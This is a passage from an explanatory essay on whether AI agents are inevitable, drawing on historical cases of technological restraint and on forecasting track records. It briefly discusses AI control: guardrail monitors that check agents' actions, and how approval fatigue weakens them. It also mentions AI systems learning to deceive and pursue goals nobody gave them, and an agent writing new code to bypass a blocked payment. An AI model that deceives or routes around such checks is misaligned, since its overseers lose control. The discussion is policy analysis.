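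Solar panels produce no power at night, so solar power needs storage to become a close substitute for coal. Subsidies greatly affected when solar power became cheap and how much coal people burned in the meantime, though a determinist may be right that it would have become cheap eventually, since physics allowed it.

### Changing the order of arrival

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection is in place before the danger arrives. For example, a government might pay for faster vaccine production while restricting work on making viruses more infectious.

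Deciding which technology to speed up requires a forecast of how research on one affects the other. Suppose a new way to attack computers is five years away and the defence against it is seven, which leaves two years of exposure. Extra funding brings the defence forward by 18 months, cutting the exposure to six months. But if the same research also brings the attack forward by a year, the exposure lasts 18 months and starts sooner. If it brings the attack forward by more than 18 months, the exposure is longer than it would have been without the funding.

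It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, so it may be better to give defenders early access than to speed up or delay the whole technology. The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, because the order is easiest to change when people know least about the effects.

Some protections would help whether powerful agents arrive in one year or ten. Even a simple purchasing agent needs reliable spending limits, fraud detection and proof of identity, and companies could develop these before giving agents large budgets.

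### Could research make tools competitive with agents?

A temporary subsidy for better tools might not be enough, even though tools and agents look like close substitutes for many jobs, such as ordering the furniture maker's hinges. Clean energy could catch up because research removed its disadvantages, but a tool that waits for a person always takes some of that person's time.

Research can at least reduce that time. In the earlier example, a manager took six minutes to approve each order, at a cost of $6. Suppose better software checked the supplier, highlighted anything unusual and let her make an equally good decision in 30 seconds. Her approval would then cost 50 cents. Since it would still cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, it would pay for itself whenever the average error cost more than about $33, compared with $400 before. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep the approval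 even after the subsidy ended.

Tools and agents also share much of their technology, which makes it harder to favour one permanently. Acemoglu's lecture notes describe this with a number δ. In his model, the productivity of research on technology H relative to research on technology L is proportional to

(N_H / N_L)^δ

where N_H and N_L measure how far each has developed. If δ is 1, progress in each field helps only that field. A subsidy that made tools four times as developed as agents would then make further research on tools four times as productive by comparison. If δ is 0, progress in either field helps both equally, and the subsidy leaves no such advantage. A better language model improves tools and agents alike, so δ is probably low for research on the models themselves. It may be higher for research on approval software or on keeping agents within their instructions.

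### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to develop a powerful AI system that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Current chatbots learn largely by imitating people and earning rewards, which Bengio and colleagues think can teach them to deceive and to pursue goals nobody gave them. The researchers would train Scientist AI to explain what people say and do rather than to imitate them.

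A prediction can also influence the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To prevent the system from using this influence, its developers could ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no effect. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which would bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. This expectation is untested, because their paper is a research plan for a system nobody had built.

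Scientist AI could suggest an experiment or estimate which supplier will deliver on time, but it wouldn't run the experiment or place the order, so users would give up having an AI that carries out tasks by itself. As with Karnofsky's tools, however, anyone with access could connect it to a program that acts on its answers.

Scientist AI has a better chance commercially as a guardrail, a second system that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. Suppose one in 10,000 actions is dangerous, and the guardrail catches 99% of dangerous actions but also stops 1% of harmless ones. It would stop about 101 of every 10,000 actions. If each took six minutes to review, a person could check the stopped actions in about ten hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 1,000 hours. But about 100 of the 101 would be false alarms, so the reviewer might stop paying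 attention.

Guardrails could let a company keep most of the speed of its agents, so it is much easier to persuade companies to accept them than a ban on agents. They would also make active participation safer without preventing it. Bengio and colleagues propose them partly in case society builds powerful agents despite the risks.

### Stopping short of full autonomy

Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face took a more direct approach. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls:

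1. The model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. The model chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. The model decides which steps to take, in what order and when to stop.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". A purchasing agent could request quotes, place orders and pay suppliers without approval and still be at level four, provided developers had written all those functions. Their proposal therefore permits many active participants, but it would rule out an agent that wrote and ran new code to pay another way when a payment was blocked.

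"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" reviews research and product marketing, and compares the benefits and risks of autonomy for values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy can make a system more helpful, but it also lets mistakes spread further and gives attackers more to exploit. The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for human control where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it has little bearing on routine tasks such as ordering hinges.

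The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy, which is hard to accept now that companies use coding agents to build software they would once have bought. A developer can keep much of the benefit of these agents by running their code in a sealed environment with no access to customer data or bank accounts. Such limits could survive competition in most coding work, where they barely reduce an agent's usefulness. They would be harder to keep in work where agents need access to many live systems.

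In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases autonomously, because such an agent could drain a user's bank account. By 2026, agents were spending real money in demonstrations and shopping through users' accounts. That year, some of the same researchers described approval fatigue, which also weakens the human control they want to keep.

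### AI that makes workers more valuable

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with wages and power than with agents escaping control. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) argues that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more capable. They would prefer, for instance, AI that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The company would save less on wages but get better work, or work that nobody could do before.

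Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to fund such technology and to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. They say the United States taxes labour at over 25% and equipment and software at a far lower rate. Suppose that, before tax, a company can pay a worker $100 to do a job or spend $110 on software to do it. With a 25% tax on labour and 5% on software, the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the company automates even though the worker is cheaper to society. With a 15% tax on both, the worker costs $115 and the software $126.50, so the company keeps the worker.

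Equal taxes would prevent this kind of wasteful automation, but a firm would still automate the job if the software cost $1. As agents get cheaper, AI that complements workers will remain mainly where the worker adds something valuable that an agent can't. Such work could be a large part of the economy or a shrinking one, depending on how capable agents become. In Sytsma's simulations, the economy with agents typically ended up about 65% larger than the one with only tools, so giving up agents altogether could cost far more than any tax reform.

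### Does steering only delay the outcome?

Barnett and colleagues would answer that all these policies only delay the outcome. The economic theory suggests this is true of only some of them. If human approval remains expensive, companies will drop it soon after a subsidy or rule ends. If research done while the policy is in force makes approval cheap enough to pay for itself, companies have a reason to keep it, just as China kept building solar plants.

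Competition could still erase such differences over centuries, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but only if it is strong enough to make them hard to sustain. Keller points out that the Amish still exist despite modern pressures and incentives, whereas in a feudal era stronger neighbours would have conquered less efficient societies. The United States protects the Amish from conquest, so their survival depends on an institution that limits competition.

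The AI researcher Jan Kulveit questions another assumption in the Mechanize essay, that humanity's ability to coordinate won't change. He accepts that humanity coordinates poorly today but thinks it is improving, and that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose its path through technology. He describes a race between people building technology for coordination and people building AI that makes human labour worthless.

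This is a good objection to any argument that treats past failures to cooperate as permanent. In the earlier game between two firms, restraint was easier to sustain when each firm could quickly discover the other's cheating, so software that detected unauthorised agents could support an agreement that would otherwise fail. But Kulveit does not measure the trend he describes, and some readers gave his side of the race almost no chance of winning.

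The Norwegian metalworkers are a small example of the growth he has in mind. They began the 1970s knowing little about computers, paid experts to help them understand the new systems, and ended the decade with a formal say in how factories used computers. They could insist on this partly because the factories needed their work. If agents replace most workers before similar agreements exist, those workers will have much less bargaining power.

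## Profitable technologies that were held back

The Norwegian metalworkers bargained over how factories would use computers but did not try to keep computers out. Refusing a profitable technology altogether is harder. Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can't refuse one for long when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage, and they expect AI to offer one.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects possible exceptions, cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied three in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials for vaccines.

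### Three refusals and what they cost

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate. The most discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that less sunlight reaches the ground. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

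No country has tried solar geoengineering. Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Between 2010 and 2023, researchers planned two outdoor experiments but carried out neither. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against the tests. Governments are unwilling to use the method because nobody has measured its risks, and opposition to experiments prevents researchers from measuring them.

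This restraint is weakening. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), a small American company, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits", while the better-funded Stardust has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that Stardust planned to start outdoor tests as early as April 2026.

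The estimated benefit also depends on the method working. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) writes that after six decades of research nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. For example, if a war or a financial collapse stopped the spraying, the warming it had hidden would arrive very quickly.

Nuclear power is a better-tested technology, and countries have treated it very differently. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, according to Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (AI Impacts, 2023). Heninger attributes both increases to safety rules that regulators kept tightening, sometimes while a plant was under construction.

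He estimates that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. If it replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the country would save $16 billion and avoid about 20,000 deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives but almost no money.

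Voters and politicians made the decision more directly in Europe. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany also decided to close its plants after Fukushima. Holding back a technology can do more harm than using it. Heninger cites a study that found that closing half of Germany's plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year, while the benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year.

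The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* offers a simpler explanation, that construction stalled because nuclear plants cost too much to build. But rules affect costs, so the two explanations overlap. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which suggests that the cost doesn't depend on physics alone.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease naturally. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months. That would have saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives if every month of the pandemic did equal damage. Comparing deaths in the years before and after vaccination began gives a much lower estimate of about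 20,000 lives. Researchers ran a COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Ethics committees, known in the United States as institutional review boards, can block challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers. A board faces a scandal if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for rejecting a trial that would have saved thousands of people. The boards' caution may also have done less harm than AI Impacts estimates. In Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, a specialist points out that COVID-19 was common enough for companies to run ordinary trials with 30,000–40,000 people per vaccine. A published challenge study had 36 participants, all young and healthy, so it provided little evidence about older patients.

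### Who would have received the money

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the three cases. The biggest reason it gives for doubting them is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A technology may be worth $1 trillion to the world but only $10 billion to anyone in a position to pursue it.

This is a serious weakness in the geoengineering case. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the benefit to the whole world. Much of the value of nuclear power also comes from preventing deaths, which doesn't add to an electricity company's profits.

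The vaccine case is harder to judge. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by launching two months earlier, but according to the summary, this is doubtful because demand wasn't changing that quickly. If a company would earn $10 billion from its vaccine either way, receiving the money two months sooner is worth only about $167 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. The company would gain billions only by taking sales from rivals.

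A company that deploys a purchasing agent keeps the savings itself, at least until competition forces it to pass them on to customers. The incentive to use agents is therefore more direct than in any of these cases, and probably harder to resist.

### The bombs nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a wider range of examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The American physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States gave up weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

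Maas also counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. This matters because Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as their main evidence that restraint fails. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found that 31 countries had at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 had launched a programme and 10 had acquired weapons. So 14 countries never went beyond exploring, but most of those that started a programme succeeded. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

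Many countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, relied on American protection instead. That protection was a substitute for the weapons, as a determinist could point out, but it existed only because governments had negotiated alliances.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because dangerous weapons and failed treaties are more memorable than technologies that were never built. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers gave it up for political or moral reasons.

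This is a good point, but a search for examples of restraint has the opposite bias, because it leaves out technologies that spread despite opposition. Maas's survey therefore shows that restraint happens, but it can't show how often. Some of his examples also involve little deliberate restraint. For instance, inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas calls the essay an initial primer and says many of the cases need further study.

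### The case against these examples

Barnett and colleagues answer most of this. They discount nuclear power because it had substitutes, and human cloning because it pays off slowly. They also give three examples of governments that failed to control technologies with no real substitute: Catholic monarchies with the printing press, Britain with industrial machinery, and the United States with encryption.

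They are largely right about nuclear power. Countries without reactors still had electricity, and Heninger's own figures show almost no saving compared with natural gas. But people can create substitutes on purpose, as Drago points out and as governments did by subsidising solar power, so a technology that has no substitute today may not always be irreplaceable.

Their argument about cloning depends on whose advantage they mean. A country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for the clones to grow up, but a clinic could charge its customers immediately. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf describes how the magazine *Wired* promoted cloning after Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. In a 2001 cover story, *Wired* predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months and reported that some wealthy people already wanted clones.

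Karpf explains why this didn't happen. President Clinton had halted federal funding, and university researchers who went ahead anyway would have had to deceive their review boards and risk their careers. Producing Dolly had also taken 277 attempts, so a secret project would have needed a lot of time and money. This last obstacle makes cloning a weaker example of restraint. Scientists didn't announce the first monkeys cloned by the same method until 2018, so human cloning may have been much less feasible in 1998 than either side assumes.

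The printing example is weaker evidence than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Catholic rulers wanted to control what printers published rather than give up printing, and the essay treats the growth of Protestantism as evidence that they failed. But Protestantism gained few followers in Spain and Italy, where the authorities combined censorship with the Inquisition. The first press to print books in Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about whether prohibition or low demand caused the delay.

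Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed. Smugglers took the designs abroad, and skilled workers could carry them in their heads. But Britain was using the machines itself while trying to deny them to competitors, who had no reason to cooperate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI, where rivals are unlikely to consider proposed controls fair if they preserve one country's lead.

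Encryption is the determinists' best example. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials read encrypted messages. It also investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption software spread abroad, then dropped the case. According to Barnett and colleagues, the controls collapsed within five years. Anyone could copy the software almost for free, and there was no factory for officials to inspect.

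AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, also by Heninger, offers an explanation for this mixed record. He argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, because once something has been invented, imitators know that it works and how to make it. Britain and the United States were trying to contain inventions that already existed, while the opponents of geoengineering and human cloning acted before anyone had a working product.

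### Judging the advantage in advance

As Drago objected, determinists can't be proved wrong if people judge a technology's advantage only after seeing whether it spread. A fair test requires estimating that advantage beforehand.

That estimate must also leave out any rules that later made the technology more expensive. If a reactor saves $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal, and new safety rules add $30 to its costs, nobody builds it, and forty years later it looks as if nuclear power never had an advantage. American officials thought it had one in 1973, when they expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. It supplied about a fifth that year.

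Encryption and industrial machinery could be expected to bring large, quick gains, and attempts to contain them failed, as the determinists would predict. Nuclear weapons could also be expected to bring an enormous military advantage, yet 14 of the 31 countries that explored them never started a programme. Challenge trials are the best counterexample where gains would have come quickly, since a successful trial would have brought them within months. But it is uncertain how much a company would have gained, and the opportunity lasted only until the ordinary trials ended.

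The people who decide whether to restrain a technology also don't know how well it will work. Heninger points out that politicians can't easily distinguish a developer's promises about advanced AI from the hype around other technologies, so they may restrict something without realising how much they are giving up. A reader replied to the LessWrong version of the essay, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, that AI's benefits arrive much faster than those of nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy a system within a year. The objection is strong for agents because companies can measure what they save on each order. The more clearly agents pay off, the harder it will be to persuade politicians to restrict them.

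### Which conditions agents meet

Seven conditions made restraint easier in these cases. Agents meet few of them if the aim is to stop people from building agents, but more if the aim is to limit where agents may act and how much authority they have.

| Condition | Where it helped | Stopping people from building agents | Limiting agents' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Nuclear reactors | Few companies make advanced chips, but many can build agents | Most payments go through banks and card networks |
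| Visible facilities | Nuclear reactors | Large data centres are visible, but a copied model is not | Payments and prescriptions leave records |
| Available substitutes | Coal and gas instead of nuclear power | Tools can replace agents for some tasks | An agent that asks for approval is often nearly as good |
| Slow payoff | Human cloning | Agents can pay off within months | Dropping approval pays off quickly, but sometimes saves little |
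| Strong professional norms | Medicine and climate science | Weak, since developers build agents openly | Strong in medicine, weaker in purchasing |
| A memorable accident | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Incidents in 2026 led only to short pauses | A large fraud could lead to payment limits |
| Blame for whoever approves | Medical review boards | No American regulator has to approve a new agent | Doctors and finance directors can be blamed |

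These conditions don't guarantee restraint. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, but France kept its reactors running. France had turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis because it had little oil of its own. Rivalry and secrecy can also defeat a ban. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and continued to develop them in secret.

A new source of demand can also weaken restraint that has lasted for decades. Competition over AI is now loosening restrictions on nuclear power. The Roosevelt Institute reports that the American government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by mid-century, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are turning to nuclear power to meet AI's demand for electricity. The safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf criticise a 2025 presidential order to reform the nuclear regulator. Officials justified the order partly by citing an arms race in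 AI.

### Banning agents or limiting what they may do

A ban on building agents from existing models would probably fail for the same reasons the controls on encryption did. Anyone can download an open-weight model and write the software that lets it act. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the same comparison and adds that experts can take their knowledge to countries that offer better rewards.

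Governments have a better chance of stopping the development of more powerful models, because this still requires large numbers of advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that inspectors could keep track of these chips, largely because making them is complex and few places can do it. A ban on training would leave today's agents in use.

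This opportunity may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, that researchers are learning to train models across scattered computers, and that companies are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how far these changes can go before control becomes impossible. A training ban might also need almost perfect compliance, far more than limits on nuclear reactors did. AI Impacts notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world.

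Limits on authority are easier to enforce because an agent usually needs someone else's cooperation to act. A bank can require a person to confirm any payment above $5,000, and a pharmacy can refuse a prescription that no doctor has approved. Neither needs to know which model the agent uses or who built it. These limits can also be useful even if some companies evade them. If 5% of companies evaded the bank's rule, a person would still confirm payments above $5,000 at the other 95%.

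Challenge trials are the closest precedent because review boards limited a method that researchers already had. The boards didn't abolish it, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, for diseases such as malaria and influenza. Companies that once needed persuading now include such trials in their plans, according to Citeline's *World’s Largest Commercial Human Challenge Trials Unit Launched*. Limits on AI agents could likewise last for decades in some fields and loosen as people gain experience with the agents.

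Limits on AI agents are most likely to last where a mistake would be serious, a short delay does little harm and local rules bind every competitor, as with prescriptions. Furniture orders meet these conditions less well, because foreign competitors may escape the rule. Limits would be hardest to maintain in high-frequency trading or computer network defence, where an agent that waits even a minute for a person may be useless.

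## How forecasters have handled claims of inevitability

Barnett and colleagues expect limits like these to give way eventually. That is a forecast, and researchers have checked how accurate past forecasts about technology were. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

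Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. The claims that every company must adopt AI agents and that agents will replace most workers are about effects, whereas the claim that developers would build agents was about the technology.

### A hundred "very likely" innovations

In 1967, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half to have arrived on time. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight people with scientific and industrial experience rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable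 prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included months of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

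Kahn and Wiener didn't attach a probability to each item, but Muehlhauser estimated how sure they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that implied a chance of up to 83%, so they must have considered the first 100 more likely than that. Forecasters who are more than 83% sure and right 45% of the time are badly overconfident. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which makes their record easier to excuse.

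About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. This is good evidence for the determinists, because AI agents belong to the field where confident forecasts did best, and "pervasive business use of computers" was a forecast about adoption as well as invention. That forecast didn't cover how much authority businesses would give their computers.

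### How to count a hit

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a fixed rule about timing to a larger sample. The forecasts looked at least ten years ahead and came from 16 documents by organisations such as the United Nations and NASA. Mullins's team could verify 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic ones.

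| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Judging a trend without measuring it | 37 | 41% |
| Building a model | 109 | 38% |
| Writing scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Expert opinion scored lowest, but nearly all of its forecasts came from one study published in 1964, so the score may reflect that study more than experts in general.

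The results don't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The expert forecasts scored below 21%, and the statistical test only failed to show that they were truly worse than guessing. The 21% figure also assumes that every predicted event happens within a 59-year period, although some never happen. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds this baseline unconvincing, even though his employer commissioned Mullins's study.

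The rule for success gave longer-range forecasts more room for error. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still succeed, while a ten-year forecast could miss by only three. This makes the similar success rates of forecasts for more than 20 years ahead (36%) and ten-year forecasts (34%) less reassuring. Mullins also reports that forecasters were too early about as often as they were too late, but this covers only events that eventually happened, which excludes 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. An invention forecast for 1985 that still hasn't arrived was also forecast too early, so forecasters were probably more optimistic overall than this finding suggests.

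People who study the same forecasters disagree about how well they did. Holden Karnofsky, who made the early case for Tool AI, later had researchers score predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he reports that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. He considers this respectable for people who were mostly making casual guesses. The software engineer Dan Luu judges futurists much more harshly, and puts the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, one of the best known, at 7%. Kurzweil relies on exponential trends in computing, much like those Albright recommends looking for, but even a correct forecast of a chip's speed doesn't show what people will use it for.

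### The countries that never built the bomb

Nuclear weapons offer a more detailed test, because experts issued forecasts about them for decades and often called their spread inevitable. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts from 1945 onwards. Until 1964, an overwhelming majority of the studies suggested that more and more countries would acquire the bomb. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far done so. Canada was arguably already an exception, since according to a 1962 estimate it had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

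| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear states within ten years | 2 (China and Israel) |
| President Kennedy, 1963 | 15–25 new nuclear states by the 1970s | About 3, counting India's 1974 test |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | Up to 32 nuclear states by 1995 | 6–8, depending on whether India and Pakistan count |

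Even today's total of nine is far below the figures that Kennedy and Beaton gave. The forecasters were much better at naming the countries that might build the bomb than at predicting how many would. According to Yusuf, every country that later built it had appeared on a list of suspects. Of the eight countries McNamara named, China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built the bomb, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did. Long lists make such success easier, because a forecaster who names 30 countries will probably include the few that go on to build it.

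Yusuf blames the early errors partly on forecasters treating technical ability as the main cause of the spread of nuclear weapons and giving too little weight to whether governments wanted them. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, ranked countries largely by their industrial and technical capacity and concluded that 12 of them could produce a few bombs within five years. Only two of the 12, France and China, had tested one by 1965. A forecast that companies will let AI agents make payments because the software is good enough would repeat this mistake.

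Experts also made the opposite error of predicting too late a date. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, and repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test in August 1949. They expected a determined rival to succeed four years later than it did, but greatly overestimated how many other countries would follow. The same could happen with agents, so if developers build them sooner than expected, that would not be evidence that everyone will soon have to use them.

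Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think, so this is modest evidence that expertise can improve long-range forecasts. By 1988 the specialists also had four decades of mistaken forecasts to learn from.

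### How the forecast narrowed the choices

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the belief in inevitable spread limited the policies that American experts were willing to consider. He traces part of the problem to the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. Biologists use it for cells that multiply by dividing. Applied to weapons, it suggests that they multiply by themselves, without any government deciding to build them, that each new case sets off others, and that only outside intervention can stop the process.

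If the number of nuclear states can only rise, policy can affect only how fast. Yusuf reports that in 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that the most realistic aim was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Barnett and colleagues describe a similarly limited choice about full automation. Pelopidas thinks the belief that proliferation would continue led experts to favour controlling the supply of nuclear technology over trying to understand why governments wanted it. He thinks it also led them to favour slowing arms races over disarmament.

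States have given up nuclear weapons, or the pursuit of them, much more often than this outlook allows. Pelopidas counts 39 countries that engaged in nuclear activity that might have led to weapons, a broader count than Bleek's 31. Of these, 28 gave it up and ten succeeded. Egypt abandoned its nuclear ambitions around 1970, even though Israel's programme was becoming better known and Egypt had just lost a war to Israel. In the early 1990s, South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to return the Soviet weapons on their territory. The number of nuclear states fell from ten in 1991 to six in 1996, or from eleven to seven if India counts.

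Experts often found such reversals hard to believe. Intelligence officials remained suspicious of South Africa long after inspectors had finished their work. When American forces found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, experts first suggested that someone had moved, hidden or destroyed them. People who expect a technology to spread may remember each new adopter as confirmation and dismiss each withdrawal as a pause or a trick. They could likewise dismiss a company's decision to stop using AI agents.

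Pelopidas shows that experts shared an assumption, but it is harder to show that it caused the policies. Governments had other reasons to prefer gradual arms control, including distrust of their rivals. And the same generation that considered the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and called on most countries to forgo them.

The treaty also makes the forecasts harder to judge. Kennedy may have been wrong about the 1970s partly because governments acted on warnings like his. McNamara made his estimate in a memorandum that considered how weapons would spread with and without a ban on nuclear tests, so he plainly thought policy could affect the result. A warning that prompts people to prevent a disaster is useful even if the forecast then turns out to be wrong. Someone who says the outcome will happen whatever governments do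 can't defend a failed forecast this way.

### Supersonic airliners

In the early 1960s, airlines had just replaced propellers with jets, and flying faster than sound looked like the next step. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde. Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on Concorde. Supporters argued that without the programme, the United States would lose the market to its rivals.

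American aviation officials forecast that airlines would buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Twenty-six airlines reserved 122 delivery positions for Boeing's planned supersonic aircraft. Boeing designed its slower 747 to convert easily into a freighter, partly because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over long passenger routes.

Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic design in 1971, before a prototype had flown. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the last retired in 2003. The Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year. Boeing, by contrast, built more than 1,500 of its subsonic 747s.

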